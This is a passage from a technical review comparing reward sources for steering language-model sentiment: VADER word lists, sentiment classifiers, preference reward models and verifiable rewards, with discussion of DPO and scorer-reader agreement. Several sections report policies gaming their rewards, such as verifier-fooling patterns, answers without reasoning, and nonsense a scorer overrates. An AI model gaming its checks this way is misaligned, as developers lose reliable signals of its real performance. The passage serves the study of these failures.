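| Pythia-70m | 81% | 92% | 0.042 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-160m | 82% | 91% | 0.093 | 0.014 |

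The probes mostly recovered whether a word was positive or negative, but hardly recovered its value. In the 125-million-parameter model, the probe scored "masterpiece" at 1.3 (true value 3.1) and "boring" at −2.8 (true value −1.3), and wrongly gave "precious" a negative score.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1 and is about 0 for unrelated rankings. A tau of 0.093 means the probe ordered about 55 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

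Marks and colleagues call the correlation for Pythia-160m strongly significant. The p-value of 0.014 means that unrelated rankings would produce a tau this far from zero only about 1.4 percent of the time. That is evidence that the correlation isn't zero, but the p-value depends on the number of words as well as the strength of the relationship. The reported figures imply a few hundred words, which is enough for even a very weak correlation to pass the usual significance test.

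The low values could result from a poor probe or a poorly trained model, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Marks and colleagues suggest that a linear regression on five layers may be too weak to recover such fine distinctions, especially from unbalanced training data. But they also found that the probe did worse on words that the trained model seldom wrote, which is consistent with the model never having learned those words' values.

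The good results on sign are also weak evidence that the reward changed the models. The researchers used VADER's own list to decide which distances to make negative, so the probe learned the signs from that list. Its success shows that the models' activations differ between positive and negative words, but language models tend to represent that difference before any reinforcement learning. Showing that the reward caused the difference would require running the same probe on the models before that training, and the researchers report no such test.

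The two sets of figures are also hard to reconcile. If the words were evenly split between positive and negative, signs this accurate would be enough to produce a tau above 0.3, because the probe would rank most positive words above most negative ones. Either nearly all the words in the correlation test had the same sign, or the two tests used different words or predictions.

The experiment therefore shows that the argument from transparency is incomplete, because researchers can read a word-list reward in full and still not know what a policy has learned from it.

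### Programmed rewards in mathematics and code

Outside sentiment steering, programmed rewards have become much more important since 2024. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program that checks whether the answer is correct replaces the reward model. It compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the code written for a programming problem against test cases.

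*DeepSeek-R1* is the best-known example. DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, on the sum of two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. In 10,400 training steps, the rule-based scorer scored about 5.3 million outputs, and the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. DeepSeek says it did not use neural reward models on reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are susceptible to reward gaming in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

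DeepSeek still used learned rewards for some tasks. R1-Zero was limited at writing and general questions, and for the full R1 the company trained one reward model for helpfulness, on 66,000 pairs of answers, and another for safety. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. The report thus supports the claim that learned rewards become unreliable under heavy optimization, but it also shows that a leading advocate of rule-based rewards turned to learned ones where it had no way to check the answer.

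More recent models divide the work similarly. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on another large language model, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a generative reward model for tasks without a checkable answer. Even science and mathematics answers are scored by learned verifiers, which beat a standard rule-based checker by an average of 2 percent in a test over 450 training steps.

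Rules can fail on mathematics because a correct answer can take many forms. A program that expects "1/2" may reject "0.5", and *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* reports that rule-based checkers miss correct answers for this reason. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), which presents the same study, reports that learned verifiers were much more accurate on a fixed set of answers. During reinforcement learning, however, the policy learned to produce patterns that the verifiers wrongly accepted, so its reward rose without a matching improvement in its answers. A scorer's accuracy on existing text therefore does not reliably predict how well it will work as a reward.

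Policies game programmed rewards too. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, describe models that answer medical multiple-choice questions for a reward based on the correct letter and format. Some put the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning. Tarek and Beheshti added penalties for the behaviours they had observed, and one penalty just counts the words before the reasoning section. They needed no labelled training data, and a reader can see why an output lost points, but they could only penalise tricks that somebody had already noticed.

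### Why the argument carries over only in part

A program can check a sum almost perfectly because the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The sentiment of a passage does depend on how people read it. VADER can't measure that directly, so it estimates sentiment from the words in the passage.

VADER scores the sentence "She lost her best friend" as positive. Its word list gives "lost" −1.3, "best" 3.2 and "friend" 2.2. These add up to 4.1, which VADER converts to a score of 0.73, higher than its score for "great". The program has applied its rules correctly and would return 0.73 every time. A programmer could add a rule about losing people, but there are many ways to report a death or a betrayal in pleasant words, and no test could confirm that the rules covered them all.

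Only some of the benefits listed by *What Broke & Why* therefore apply when the task is sentiment. VADER still takes little compute, gives repeatable scores and is open to inspection. But its scores can't be verified the way a mathematical answer can, and the book limits its argument to tasks where a program can check the result. VADER is also open to the objection made against learned reward models, that they are approximations with gaps the policy can find. Researchers can look for VADER's gaps in advance by inspecting its code, but reinforcement learning can exploit them without access to the code if some of the sampled continuations score higher than they deserve.

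People who train models on fiction usually contrast creative writing, which has no correct answer to check against, with mathematics and programming. *StoryAlign* (2026) and *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), two papers on reward models for stories, both make this distinction. Ziegler and colleagues made it in 2019, before the term "verifiable rewards" was in use.

On that view, the choice depends on what the developer means by positive text. If a company wants product descriptions free of words such as "horrible" and "dreadful", a program can check them perfectly against a word list, and a preference reward model would add cost and uncertainty without any benefit. Software that helps a novelist make a scene feel hopeful has a goal that only readers can judge. VADER is a proxy for that judgment, and the developer has to measure how well the two agree.

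Many writing tasks contain both kinds of goal, and some developers use rules for the part they can count. When R1 mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, DeepSeek added a simple word-list reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The model's performance fell slightly, but its reasoning became easier to read. Readers rarely disagree about whether a word is English, so the count was a good measure of the problem.

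*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) applies rule-based scoring to writing style. The researchers trained a language model to write more like human experts, using a second language model as the judge that set the reward. During training, the model's sentence lengths, paragraphs and use of semicolons became less like those of human writers. Adding programmed rewards for these features brought them closer to the human pattern than they had been before training, without lowering the judge's scores.

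## The case for a ready-made sentiment classifier

VADER misclassifies "She lost her best friend" because it adds up the values of separate words. A sentiment classifier learns from labeled examples which combinations of words go with which label, so it has no fixed value for "best". If enough hostile reviews contain the phrase "I want my money back", the classifier can learn to treat it as a complaint without anyone rating the phrase or writing a rule for it.

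Sentiment labels are usually free because people who review films and products give a star rating along with their text. Researchers can treat high ratings as positive labels and low ratings as negative ones. Others have already published classifiers trained on such data, so anyone who wants to steer a model towards positive text can download one instead of paying labelers. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, add that a preference reward model needs choices between texts with the same opening, and that no such data exist for many of the qualities developers might want to control.

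### From a classifier's output to a reward

A two-way classifier computes log-odds ℓ and converts them into a probability p that the label is "positive":

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

Either number can serve as the reward. Both rank texts in the same order, but they lead to different policies because the best policy depends on the gaps between scores. It multiplies the base model's probability for each continuation by exp(score/β). The table gives this multiplier for four continuations, relative to the first. The two rewards have different scales, so each has its own β.

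| Log-odds | Probability | Multiplier with probability as reward (β = 0.1) | Multiplier with log-odds as reward (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 45 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 124 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 148 | 55 |

The last continuation gains only 1.2 times as much as the one before it when the reward is the probability, but 7.4 times as much when the reward is the log-odds. Using the probability therefore does little to push the generated text beyond clearly positive, while using log-odds keeps pushing it further whether or not a reader would notice any difference.

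Log-odds have an advantage over probabilities when text is very negative. If an opening is so hostile that a typical continuation has log-odds of −8, a milder continuation at −4 scores 4 higher in log-odds but less than 0.02 higher in probability, a difference that other variation between samples could easily obscure during PPO training.

A third choice is the logarithm of the probability. With this reward and β = 1, the best policy is proportional to ρ(y|x) · p. If the classifier's probabilities are right, then by Bayes' rule this is the distribution of the base model's continuations after filtering out those that don't deserve the label "positive". Relative to the base model, a continuation with p = 0.9 is weighted nine times as heavily as one with p = 0.1. Log-odds with the same β would make that 81 times, so they favour the most positive continuations more than filtering would.

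None of these numbers directly measures how happy a text is. A classifier trained on two labels predicts which label applies, so its log-odds measure its confidence in that label. A plain recommendation can therefore outscore an ecstatic review that includes a few complaints. Ziegler and colleagues reduced their Amazon ratings to two labels, which removed the difference between a satisfied customer and a delighted one. Li and colleagues kept some of that difference by training their scorer on SST-5, a set of sentences from film reviews with five grades of sentiment.

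### The Hugging Face template

The tutorial's combination of GPT-2, IMDb reviews and a DistilBERT classifier became a template partly because Hugging Face published the trained models as well as the code. The classifier's scores for the two example sentences, 2.6 and −2.7, can't be probabilities, so the reward must be one of the network's raw outputs, which have no fixed limits. In September 2025, the *Sentiment Tuning Examples* page in the documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's training library, still listed the PPO script and two notebooks and named the same classifier.

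Padula and Soemers reused the classifier, as did *SharedRep-RLHF*, and hobbyists copy the whole setup. On the undated model page *PPO-GPT2-IMDB*, sarimahsan101 combines the tutorial's base model and classifier and describes the result as a demonstration of the core RLHF pipeline. The film review labels are the only human feedback in that pipeline, since nobody compared the policy's outputs.

Rafailov and colleagues started with the template's default models but found that they generated low-quality text and that the rewards were "somewhat inaccurate". They switched to GPT-2 large and a classifier built on RoBERTa-large, a bigger network than DistilBERT. Experiments that keep the default classifier may therefore be training on a score that another group considered too unreliable to use.

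TRL has moved away from PPO, the algorithm in the tutorial. Version 1.0 came out on 30 March 2026, according to the package's download page, *trl 1.0.0* (von Werra, 2026). In June 2026, the overview in Hugging Face's *TRL* marked the PPO trainer as experimental, but not the trainers for GRPO and the similar method RLOO.

Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* partly attributes the new version's design to the history of reward models. PPO seemed to require them, and *Direct Preference Optimization* made them optional. They then returned as verifiers, which can be ordinary functions rather than learned models. The choice of sentiment scorer therefore no longer depends on a particular algorithm. Someone repeating the tutorial today could keep the classifier and replace PPO, but the results wouldn't be directly comparable with the original ones.

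### A classifier in place of human labelers

Researchers also use classifiers to study preference reward models. They can't directly measure how much a person prefers one story ending to another, so they can't tell from an experiment with human labelers how much of that preference the reward model has captured. If a classifier chooses between the endings instead, researchers can use its score to measure how well the policy did, and train a second policy directly on that score to see what was attainable.

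In a simulation, Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward learned from the Amazon classifier's choices with training directly on the classifier's score. They needed 20,000 to 60,000 choices for the learned reward to come close to direct training. They used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with a KL target of 8 nats and repeated each training run with five random seeds. Early in training, the learned reward sometimes raised the classifier's score faster than the direct reward did.

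These numbers are higher than the 5,000 human choices that were enough in the main sentiment experiment, but the two tests measured different things. In the simulation, the policy had to score nearly as well as a policy trained on the classifier itself. In the main experiment, it had to produce continuations that labelers picked more often, and nobody could tell how far it fell short of the best possible policy by the labelers' standards. The main experiment also used a larger model. The simulation therefore shows that learning from choices can work well, but not how many human choices a project needs.

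As a simulated labeler, the Amazon classifier also differs from a person because it always picks the continuation with the higher score, however small the gap. If people chose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, they would pick the better of two continuations 52 percent of the time when the scores differed by 0.1 and 95 percent of the time when they differed by 3. The size of the gap could then be estimated from many such choices, whereas the classifier's choices show only which continuation scored higher.

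When labels are perfectly consistent, a reward model can easily learn how continuations rank, but it has difficulty learning how far apart their scores should be. The best policy depends on those gaps, so a reward model could rank every continuation correctly and still lead to a different best policy from the log-odds. The close match in the 2019 simulation suggests that this did little harm at 8 nats.

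### What learning from choices costs on film reviews

The IMDb experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization* used the same idea on a larger scale. Rafailov and colleagues first trained GPT-2 large on part of the IMDb data, then sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings. The RoBERTa classifier scored all 100,000 continuations for how likely they were to be positive. Each opening's four continuations formed six pairs, and the higher-scoring continuation in each pair counted as preferred, which gave 150,000 labeled pairs. Without the classifier, human labelers would have had to compare or rank the continuations of every opening.

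For ordinary RLHF, the researchers trained a reward model on the pairs for three passes, kept the version that did best on held-out pairs, and ran PPO on its score. They also ran PPO on the classifier's score itself. Their own method, usually called DPO, uses the pairs without a separate reward model. It starts by solving the formula for the best policy for the score:

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

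Z(x) is the total weight that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every continuation of an opening, so it cancels when two of them are compared. The gap between their scores then depends only on how far the policy has raised or lowered each one's probability, and DPO puts this gap into the Bradley-Terry model:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x) ) )

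Here y_w is the preferred continuation, y_l is the other, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the policy becomes twice as likely to write the preferred continuation and half as likely to write the other, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63. Training on many pairs moves the policy in this direction without sampling new text.

DPO outperformed PPO even though DPO learned only which continuation in each pair the classifier preferred, while PPO received the classifier's exact scores. In this experiment, the information lost by learning from choices instead of scores mattered less than how well the algorithm used the information it had.

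Poor default settings probably aren't the whole explanation. Rafailov and colleagues ran two versions of PPO on the true score, one from a standard library and one with normalized rewards and further tuning. But the paper's 22 runs covered all the methods and their settings, so each combination had few repeats.

The gap between PPO on the learned reward and PPO on the true one would more directly measure the loss from using a learned reward model. The paper plots both but gives no figure for the gap. It therefore supports the claim that choices can carry enough information for this task, but doesn't quantify the loss.

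### Choosing which pairs to label

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, used a classifier to test whether careful selection could reduce the number of labels needed. RLHF projects usually choose which openings to label at random. Das and colleagues construct a case where this fails because almost every opening provides the same information and a single rare one provides different information. A random sample probably misses the rare opening, and the resulting policy gets it wrong by a margin that doesn't shrink.

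Their method looks for pairs that differ in ways the labeled pairs have not covered. For each pair it takes the list of numbers that GPT-2 computes for one continuation and subtracts the list for the other, which gives a vector z. The uncertainty of the pair is

b = √( zᵀ V⁻¹ z ), with V = λI + Σ zₛ zₛᵀ

where the sum covers the pairs already labeled, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. Suppose z has only two entries, λ is 1, and the 99 pairs labeled so far all had z = (1, 0). Another pair of that kind has an uncertainty of 0.1, while a pair with z = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, so the program asks about the second. In a theoretical version of the method, the guaranteed limit on the policy's worst error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of labels. Halving the limit takes about four times as many labels.

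In the IMDb test, a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences for 5,000 pairs. A reward model trained on 5 percent of the pairs (about 250), chosen by the researchers' method, predicted the classifier's preferences on held-out pairs better than one trained on a random 40 percent (about 2,000). The researchers then trained policies with PPO, using 10 percent of the pairs for their method and 40 percent for random selection. The classifier scored the policy from their method higher in 60 percent of the comparisons.

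Needing fewer labels has no value when a classifier provides them for free. The saving matters only if it carries over to human labelers, and the test does not show whether it does. Unusual pairs may be the ones on which readers disagree, and a test that uses a classifier that always gives the same answer cannot reveal that disagreement. Han, Goyal and Ma returned in 2026 to the question of which IMDb pairs to label, so it was not settled by then.

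### Credit for individual words

One argument for VADER was that a program can score the text after every word, so that PPO doesn't have to work out which words earned the reward. Li and colleagues do the same with a classifier. They reward each token according to how much it changes the probability of the target sentiment:

r = σ( p(after the token) − p(before the token) )

None of the words in "I kept checking my watch" sounds negative alone, so a word list gives the policy little to learn from when a review contains that phrase. A classifier might put the probability of a positive review at 0.5 after "my" and at 0.2 after "watch". The reward for "watch" is then σ(0.2 − 0.5) = 0.43, compared with 0.5 for a token that leaves the probability unchanged. The same word could receive 0.5 or more in another sentence.

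Li and colleagues base this reward on Bayes' rule. Apart from a constant, the probability of a token in text with the target sentiment equals its probability under the base model, multiplied by the classifier's probability of that sentiment after the token and divided by the classifier's probability before it. A token should therefore be judged by how much it changes the classifier's probability. A high score after the token can be misleading, because the earlier words may already have made a positive ending almost certain.

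Li and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers gave about as good results as classifiers trained specially on partial texts, so unfinished sentences were not a serious problem. Scoring also needn't take much computation. Their scorer was built on GPT-2, which reads from left to right, so one pass over a text could in principle supply the probability after every token.

To stop the policy from adapting to the classifier's exact scoring patterns, the program sorts the rewards into intervals and moves each reward randomly within its interval. This preserves only the large differences between rewards. Without this step, both sentiment accuracy and text variety declined during training.

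The tests of steering toward positive text used negative and neutral openings, classed by how a small GPT-2 usually continued them. A classifier that had not supplied the reward judged the results.

| Method | Negative openings continued positively | Neutral openings continued positively |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with one score per text | 43% | 94% |
| Token-level reward | 69% | 97% |

The gain is largest where the policy has to reverse a text's sentiment, which is also where knowing which words reversed it should help most. But the two methods differ in other ways. PPO updated the whole model, while Li and colleagues trained only a small added component, and PPO had no random changes to its rewards. A better test is Li and colleagues' run of their own algorithm with one score per text, which learned much more slowly. So word-by-word credit is not a reason to choose a word list over a classifier,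 although VADER's credit is easier to check by hand.

The same paper combines several classifiers to control more than one quality. Averaging their scores can dilute the relevant one, because one word may determine the topic and another the mood. Li and colleagues trained a small network to set each classifier's weight for each token. On restaurant reviews with a required sentiment and cuisine, 91 percent of the texts had the right sentiment and 86 percent the right cuisine, compared with 94 and 79 percent for plain averages.

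### Approval in a review and happiness in a story

When a model writes reviews, rewarding it with a sentiment classifier can change how negative people find them. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, first trained GPT-2 on negative sentences from film, restaurant and product reviews, then penalized it whenever a sentiment classifier labeled its output negative. Crowd workers judged 76 percent of the continuations negative before the penalties and 42 percent after. When the model was first trained on a balanced mix of reviews instead, the share fell only from 36 to 30 percent, which could be chance with about 100 continuations in each group.

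Fiction is harder for a classifier trained on reviews because a review's label records whether the writer approved of something, not whether the events described were happy. "This film broke my heart" can be high praise, though a story about heartbreak is not a happy one, and a negative review can describe a cheerful wedding in detail. A network trained on such labels is likely to rely on words of approval. This may partly explain why the policy trained on the Amazon classifier lost 77 percent of its comparisons with the policy trained on human choices.

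A ready-made classifier can be retrained on the kind of text that the policy will write. Peng and colleagues did this for a related task, judging whether the behaviour described in a sentence conforms to social norms. They started with a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which one boy always behaves badly and the other well, and adapted it to plot outlines and to summaries of science-fiction stories. For each kind of fiction, its labels matched the majority judgement of crowd workers on just over 80 percent of generated sentences.

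The comic-strip classifier transferred badly to short stories about everyday life, so the researchers collected new labels for these stories and trained a classifier directly on them. The new classifier did better, matching the crowd workers on 91 percent of generated sentences, but it required the human labeling that a ready-made classifier is supposed to avoid.

Peng and colleagues also showed that it is risky to substitute one label for another that sounds similar. They compared the norm classifier's labels for 600 science-fiction sentences, half of them generated, with labels from SentiWordNet, a sentiment dictionary, and found that the two conflicted on 47 percent. Errors by either tool explain some of the disagreement, but fiction also often shows people doing the right thing in grim circumstances and villains enjoying themselves.

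A classifier retrained on the mood of fiction would fix the Amazon classifier's most obvious fault. Its labels could come from published novels, so researchers could collect them once and reuse them for any policy. A preference reward model would still have the advantage of learning from text that a language model wrote. Ziegler and colleagues compared their reward model only with the Amazon classifier, so their 77 percent result doesn't show whether a retrained classifier or a reward model would produce happier stories.

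## Which scorer agrees best with human readers

Researchers can measure a scorer's agreement with readers without training a policy, by having people and the scorer rate the same texts and comparing the results. Classifiers trained on film reviews match the labels on such reviews far more often than VADER does, but they can do worse than VADER on text unlike their training data. Most of the figures come from reviews, news and social media posts, so they are only indirect evidence about fiction.

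### VADER on tweets and on other text

Hutto and Gilbert had 20 people rate the sentiment of each of 4,200 tweets. VADER's scores had a correlation of 0.881 with the average ratings, almost the same as a single rater's 0.888. When the researchers sorted the tweets into positive, neutral and negative, VADER did better than individual people, with an F1 score of 0.96 against 0.84. (F1 combines the share of a scorer's labels that are right with the share of each category that it finds, and its maximum is 1.)

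The F1 result probably reflects the design of the test more than the quality of VADER. An average of 20 ratings is rarely close to zero, so the correct label was nearly always positive or negative, and a person who called a mildly pleasant tweet neutral would have counted as wrong. The correlation is a fairer comparison. The test also suited VADER because 200 of the tweets were variants written to test the cues in its rules.

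The paper also tested VADER on sentences from film reviews, product reviews and *New York Times* opinion pieces, and reports that it carried over to them better than other word lists did. In three of the four kinds of text, VADER did at least as well as machine-learning classifiers trained on that kind of text. However, those were the simpler classifiers of the time, and classifiers have improved a good deal since 2014, when the paper put the state of the art at about 80 percent for labelling single sentences positive or negative.

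VADER scored much lower than 0.96 in other researchers' tests. In a comparison of word lists on whole film reviews, *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) reports an F1 score of 0.60 for VADER's list, or 0.67 with training. A list that only sorts words into positive and negative scored 0.71. On single sentences from the reviews, the best list scored only 0.55, little better than guessing. Many sentences in a review only describe the plot, which may explain the drop.

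*The Association of Transformer-based Sentiment Analysis with Symptom Distress and Deterioration* (2026), a paper on psychotherapy transcripts, lists results for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), in which each sentence has its own label. *Leveraging ChatGPT As Text Annotation Tool For Sentiment Analysis* (2023) tested VADER on soccer tweets and Amazon reviews, and *Stance Prediction and Analysis of Twitter data* (2023) tested it on election posts from Ghana.

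| Text | VADER's accuracy | Another scorer on the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Election posts, positive or negative | 77% | TextBlob, another word-list tool: 71% |
| SST sentences, positive or negative | 72% | BERT-large, a neural classifier: 93% |
| Amazon reviews | 69% | GPT-3.5: F1 of 0.94 |
| Soccer tweets | 47% | GPT-3.5: F1 of 0.68 on positive tweets |
| SST sentences, five grades | 27% | BERT-large: 56% |

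The last row is the most relevant to reinforcement learning, because a reward has to separate degrees of sentiment. With five grades, random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. VADER barely improves on that, and a classifier that gets 93 percent on the two-way version is right only slightly more than half the time on five grades.

### Classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar text

On IMDb, a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 93 percent in *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (Shanto and Yadav, 2026), the best result for a single model in a comparison that included DistilBERT. *TWSSenti* (2025) reports 92 percent for BERT. These results are close to the 93 percent on SST, so a classifier trained on film reviews is the better choice for judging whether a film review is favourable.

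But IMDb's labels come from the reviewers' own star ratings, so the figures measure how well the scorers agree with a review's writer rather than its readers. The dataset also leaves out middling reviews, which makes the task easier.

A classifier can lose its advantage when it is used on another kind of text. On comments about imported food, *Machine Learning for Sentiment Analysis of Imported Food in Trinidad and Tobago* (2024) found that VADER beat a RoBERTa model that had not been fine-tuned for the task, both with two categories and with more, and on both balanced and unbalanced data. On customer-service text, *The Dark Side of AI Transformers* (2026) found DistilBERT comparable with VADER. The neural classifiers in that test gave too much weight to offensive language and missed politely worded complaints.

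For news, however, *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026) found that neural measures came closest to annotators' consensus ratings among the several measures it compared. They recovered all three categories of sentiment, while the word-list measures failed to separate them properly. These results are in-sample, which can overstate how well a model fitted to the same data performs.

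The similarity between a classifier's training data and the text it judges therefore seems to matter more than whether the scorer is learned. GPT-2's story continuations resemble neither Amazon reviews nor tweets, so none of these accuracies transfers directly to them.

### Language models as raters

A large language model can label sentiment from a written instruction, without training on labelled examples. In 2023, GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of 0.94 on both positive and negative Amazon reviews, against 0.63 and 0.60 for VADER. It left 58 texts unclassified, either calling them neutral or asking for more information. A training program would need a rule for these cases.

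Newer tests still find faults, some of which language models share with older tools. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) tested VADER, fine-tuned classifiers and nine open language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. As its title indicates, the error is systematic, and an average accuracy would hide it.

SiEBERT, one of the classifiers in that test, labels all text either positive or negative. So does the DistilBERT classifier in Hugging Face's tutorial. Much ordinary narration is neither, and a language model can label it neutral if the instruction includes that category.

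### Typical scoring errors

The examples below show five things that commonly mislead sentiment scorers. The VADER results come from applying its rules by hand.

| Difficulty | Example | VADER's result |
|---|---|---|
| Negation at a distance | I don't think anyone in the cinema had a great time. | 0.62 |
| Sarcasm | Great, another two hours I won't get back. | 0.62 |
| Mixed review | "hardly a masterpiece, but it introduces viewers to a good charitable enterprise" | Positive |
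| Plot word | You won't guess who is behind the murder until the last page. | Negative |
| Quoted speech | "Great," said the guard, and turned the key in the lock. | 0.62 |

VADER gives three of these sentences the same score as the single word "great". In the first, "don't" is too far from "great" for the negation rule to apply. A neural classifier isn't limited to a fixed distance, so it can learn to connect the two words.

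Sarcasm is harder because the words themselves are favourable. The reader has to know that nobody likes losing two hours, and word lists don't contain that knowledge.

The mixed review is from SST, where it is labeled positive. VADER also scores it as positive, but partly by accident, because it treats "hardly" as weakening the praise in "masterpiece" rather than reversing it. *ZeroTuning* (2025), a paper on improving language models without training, reports that an unmodified model classified the same sentence as negative, with an explanation that described the good points as secondary. Some readers might also judge the review negative.

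The right answer for the sentence about the murder depends on whether the task is to judge approval or mood. The sentence is a recommendation if it is a comment on a thriller, but in a story, a murder is bad news.

Quoted speech can make it unclear whose mood counts. The guard is pleased, but the prisoner presumably isn't. The labelers in the 2019 experiment had to decide for themselves how to weigh the characters' moods.

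### How often readers agree with each other

Readers disagree with each other, which limits how well any scorer can match them. Ziegler and colleagues measured this disagreement on 100 sets of four continuations from the base model. Five labelers judged each set, and then two of the researchers did.

| Who chose | Same continuation picked as happiest |
|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% |
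| Two labelers | 38 ± 2% |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44 ± 5% |
| Two researchers | 62 ± 5% |

These figures are from the paper's appendix. The main text instead gives 38 percent for researchers and labelers. For the same comparison on summaries, it gives 46 percent, which is the appendix's figure for two labelers, so the main text probably quotes the wrong row.

The 38 percent sets a ceiling for every scorer. If a share pᵢ of labelers would pick continuation i, two labelers chosen at random agree with probability Σ pᵢ². The best a scorer can do is pick the most popular continuation each time, which matches a random labeler with a probability equal to the largest share, m. For a given rate of agreement A, m is largest when the other three continuations split the remaining votes equally:

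m = ( 1 + √(12A − 3) ) / 4

With A = 0.38, m is 0.56. Differences between excerpts can only lower this average, so even a perfect scorer would match an individual labeler at most about 56 percent of the time. For the researchers' rate of 62 percent, the limit is 78 percent. An accuracy of 50 percent could therefore be excellent on this task, though it would be worthless on IMDb.

People agreed much more closely on tweets, but tweets are easier to tell apart. A random sample includes both delighted and furious tweets, whereas four continuations of one passage by one model are often nearly alike. Reinforcement learning depends on distinguishing such similar continuations, and a scorer that accurately separates clearly positive reviews from clearly negative ones may not be able to do that.

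Some of the labelers' disagreement was probably due to carelessness, since the researchers agreed with each other more often. But the researchers had written the instructions and may have had similar tastes. Averaging more judgments reduces the effect of careless mistakes but also hides real differences between readers. A continuation that everyone finds mildly pleasant can get the same average as one that half love and half dislike.

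All three kinds of scorer return a single number, so they can't distinguish these cases. VADER's word list hides some of this disagreement, because Hutto and Gilbert kept words whose ratings had a standard deviation of up to 2.5 on a scale from −4 to 4. Language models may not solve the problem. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared four of them, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with people's judgments of emotion. Its result, stated in the title, suggests that a model can give the usual answer without reproducing how much people disagree about it.

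### The sentiment of the opening

Studies of sentiment steering often confuse the sentiment of the whole text with that of the continuation. In the 2019 experiment, labelers chose the happiest continuation, but the reward function scored the opening and continuation together, as in Hugging Face's tutorial. A cheerful opening can then produce a high reward regardless of the continuation the policy generates.

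With VADER, how much a continuation raises the score also depends on the opening. Suppose the continuation's only sentiment word is "great". It raises the score of the whole text from 0 to 0.62 after a neutral opening, but only from 0.92 to 0.95 after an opening that already contains "great" three times. With β = 0.2, the best policy would multiply the odds of this continuation against a neutral one by about 23 in the first case and by about 1.2 in the second.

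A bland continuation of the cheerful opening still scores 0.92. This makes an average score hard to interpret, since a researcher could raise it just by choosing happier openings. It doesn't by itself push the policy in the wrong direction, because the opening raises the score of every continuation equally.

Scoring the continuation alone only partly solves the problem, because its meaning can depend on the opening. For example, "He was still breathing" is good news if the opening left him for dead, but bad news if the narrator is trying to kill him. A better method is to show readers and scorers the opening but compare only continuations of the same opening.

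Another reason to compare continuations of the same opening is that preference reward models learn only the differences in score between them. Correlating the models' scores with readers' ratings across many openings would test something the models were not trained to do.

### A direct test

Comparing the three scorers directly would require having people judge one set of model-written continuations and checking each scorer against those judgments. The published win rates from 2019 compare trained policies, so they reflect both the quality of the scorer and the effects of training.

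Part of this test would take little work, because Ziegler and colleagues released some of their labelers' choices along with their code. Anyone could compute how often VADER or a ready-made classifier gives the highest score to the continuation the labelers chose. They trained their reward model on the labelers' choices, so testing it fairly would require choices left out of its training, preferably from readers outside Scale's pool.

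A test with about 1,000 openings, each judged by one reader, could barely detect a gap of five percentage points between two scorers. If several readers judged each opening, the test would also show how close each scorer came to the ceiling set by how often readers agree with each other. The test should include a classifier retrained on the mood of fiction and a language model given the labelers' instructions.

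## How a language model games each scorer

A scorer can agree with readers on nearly all existing text and still make a poor reward. Tests of agreement use texts collected without regard to their scores. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring texts more common, so any text that the scorer overrates becomes more common too, even if the base model almost never wrote it.

Suppose the base model writes neutral endings 90 percent of the time and happy ones 10 percent of the time, and the scorer correctly gives these 0 and 1. The model also writes nonsense once in 10,000 attempts, and the scorer wrongly gives it 3. The scorer correctly scores 99.99 percent of the base model's output. But the best policy weights each probability by exp(score/β), so it writes nonsense 2.4 percent of the time with β = 0.5 and 95 percent of the time with β = 0.2.

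The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true reward, which in sentiment steering is how happy readers find the text. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that all scorers share the weakness of compressing a complicated human judgment into a single number. Texts of very different quality can therefore get the same score. This applies to rule-based scorers as well as learned ones, since rule-based scorers measure only what their rules cover.

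Lambert's *Lecture 9* distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimized policy also earns high scores on new openings, but the scores no longer correspond to what people wanted. Testing it on more openings with the same scorer therefore won't reveal the problem.

### Over-optimization curves

Tracking the true reward during training would take many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, then used PPO to train policies on the smaller models' scores, mostly without a KL penalty.

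The proxy reward kept rising, while the true reward rose, peaked and fell. The researchers found that one formula fitted the true reward well:
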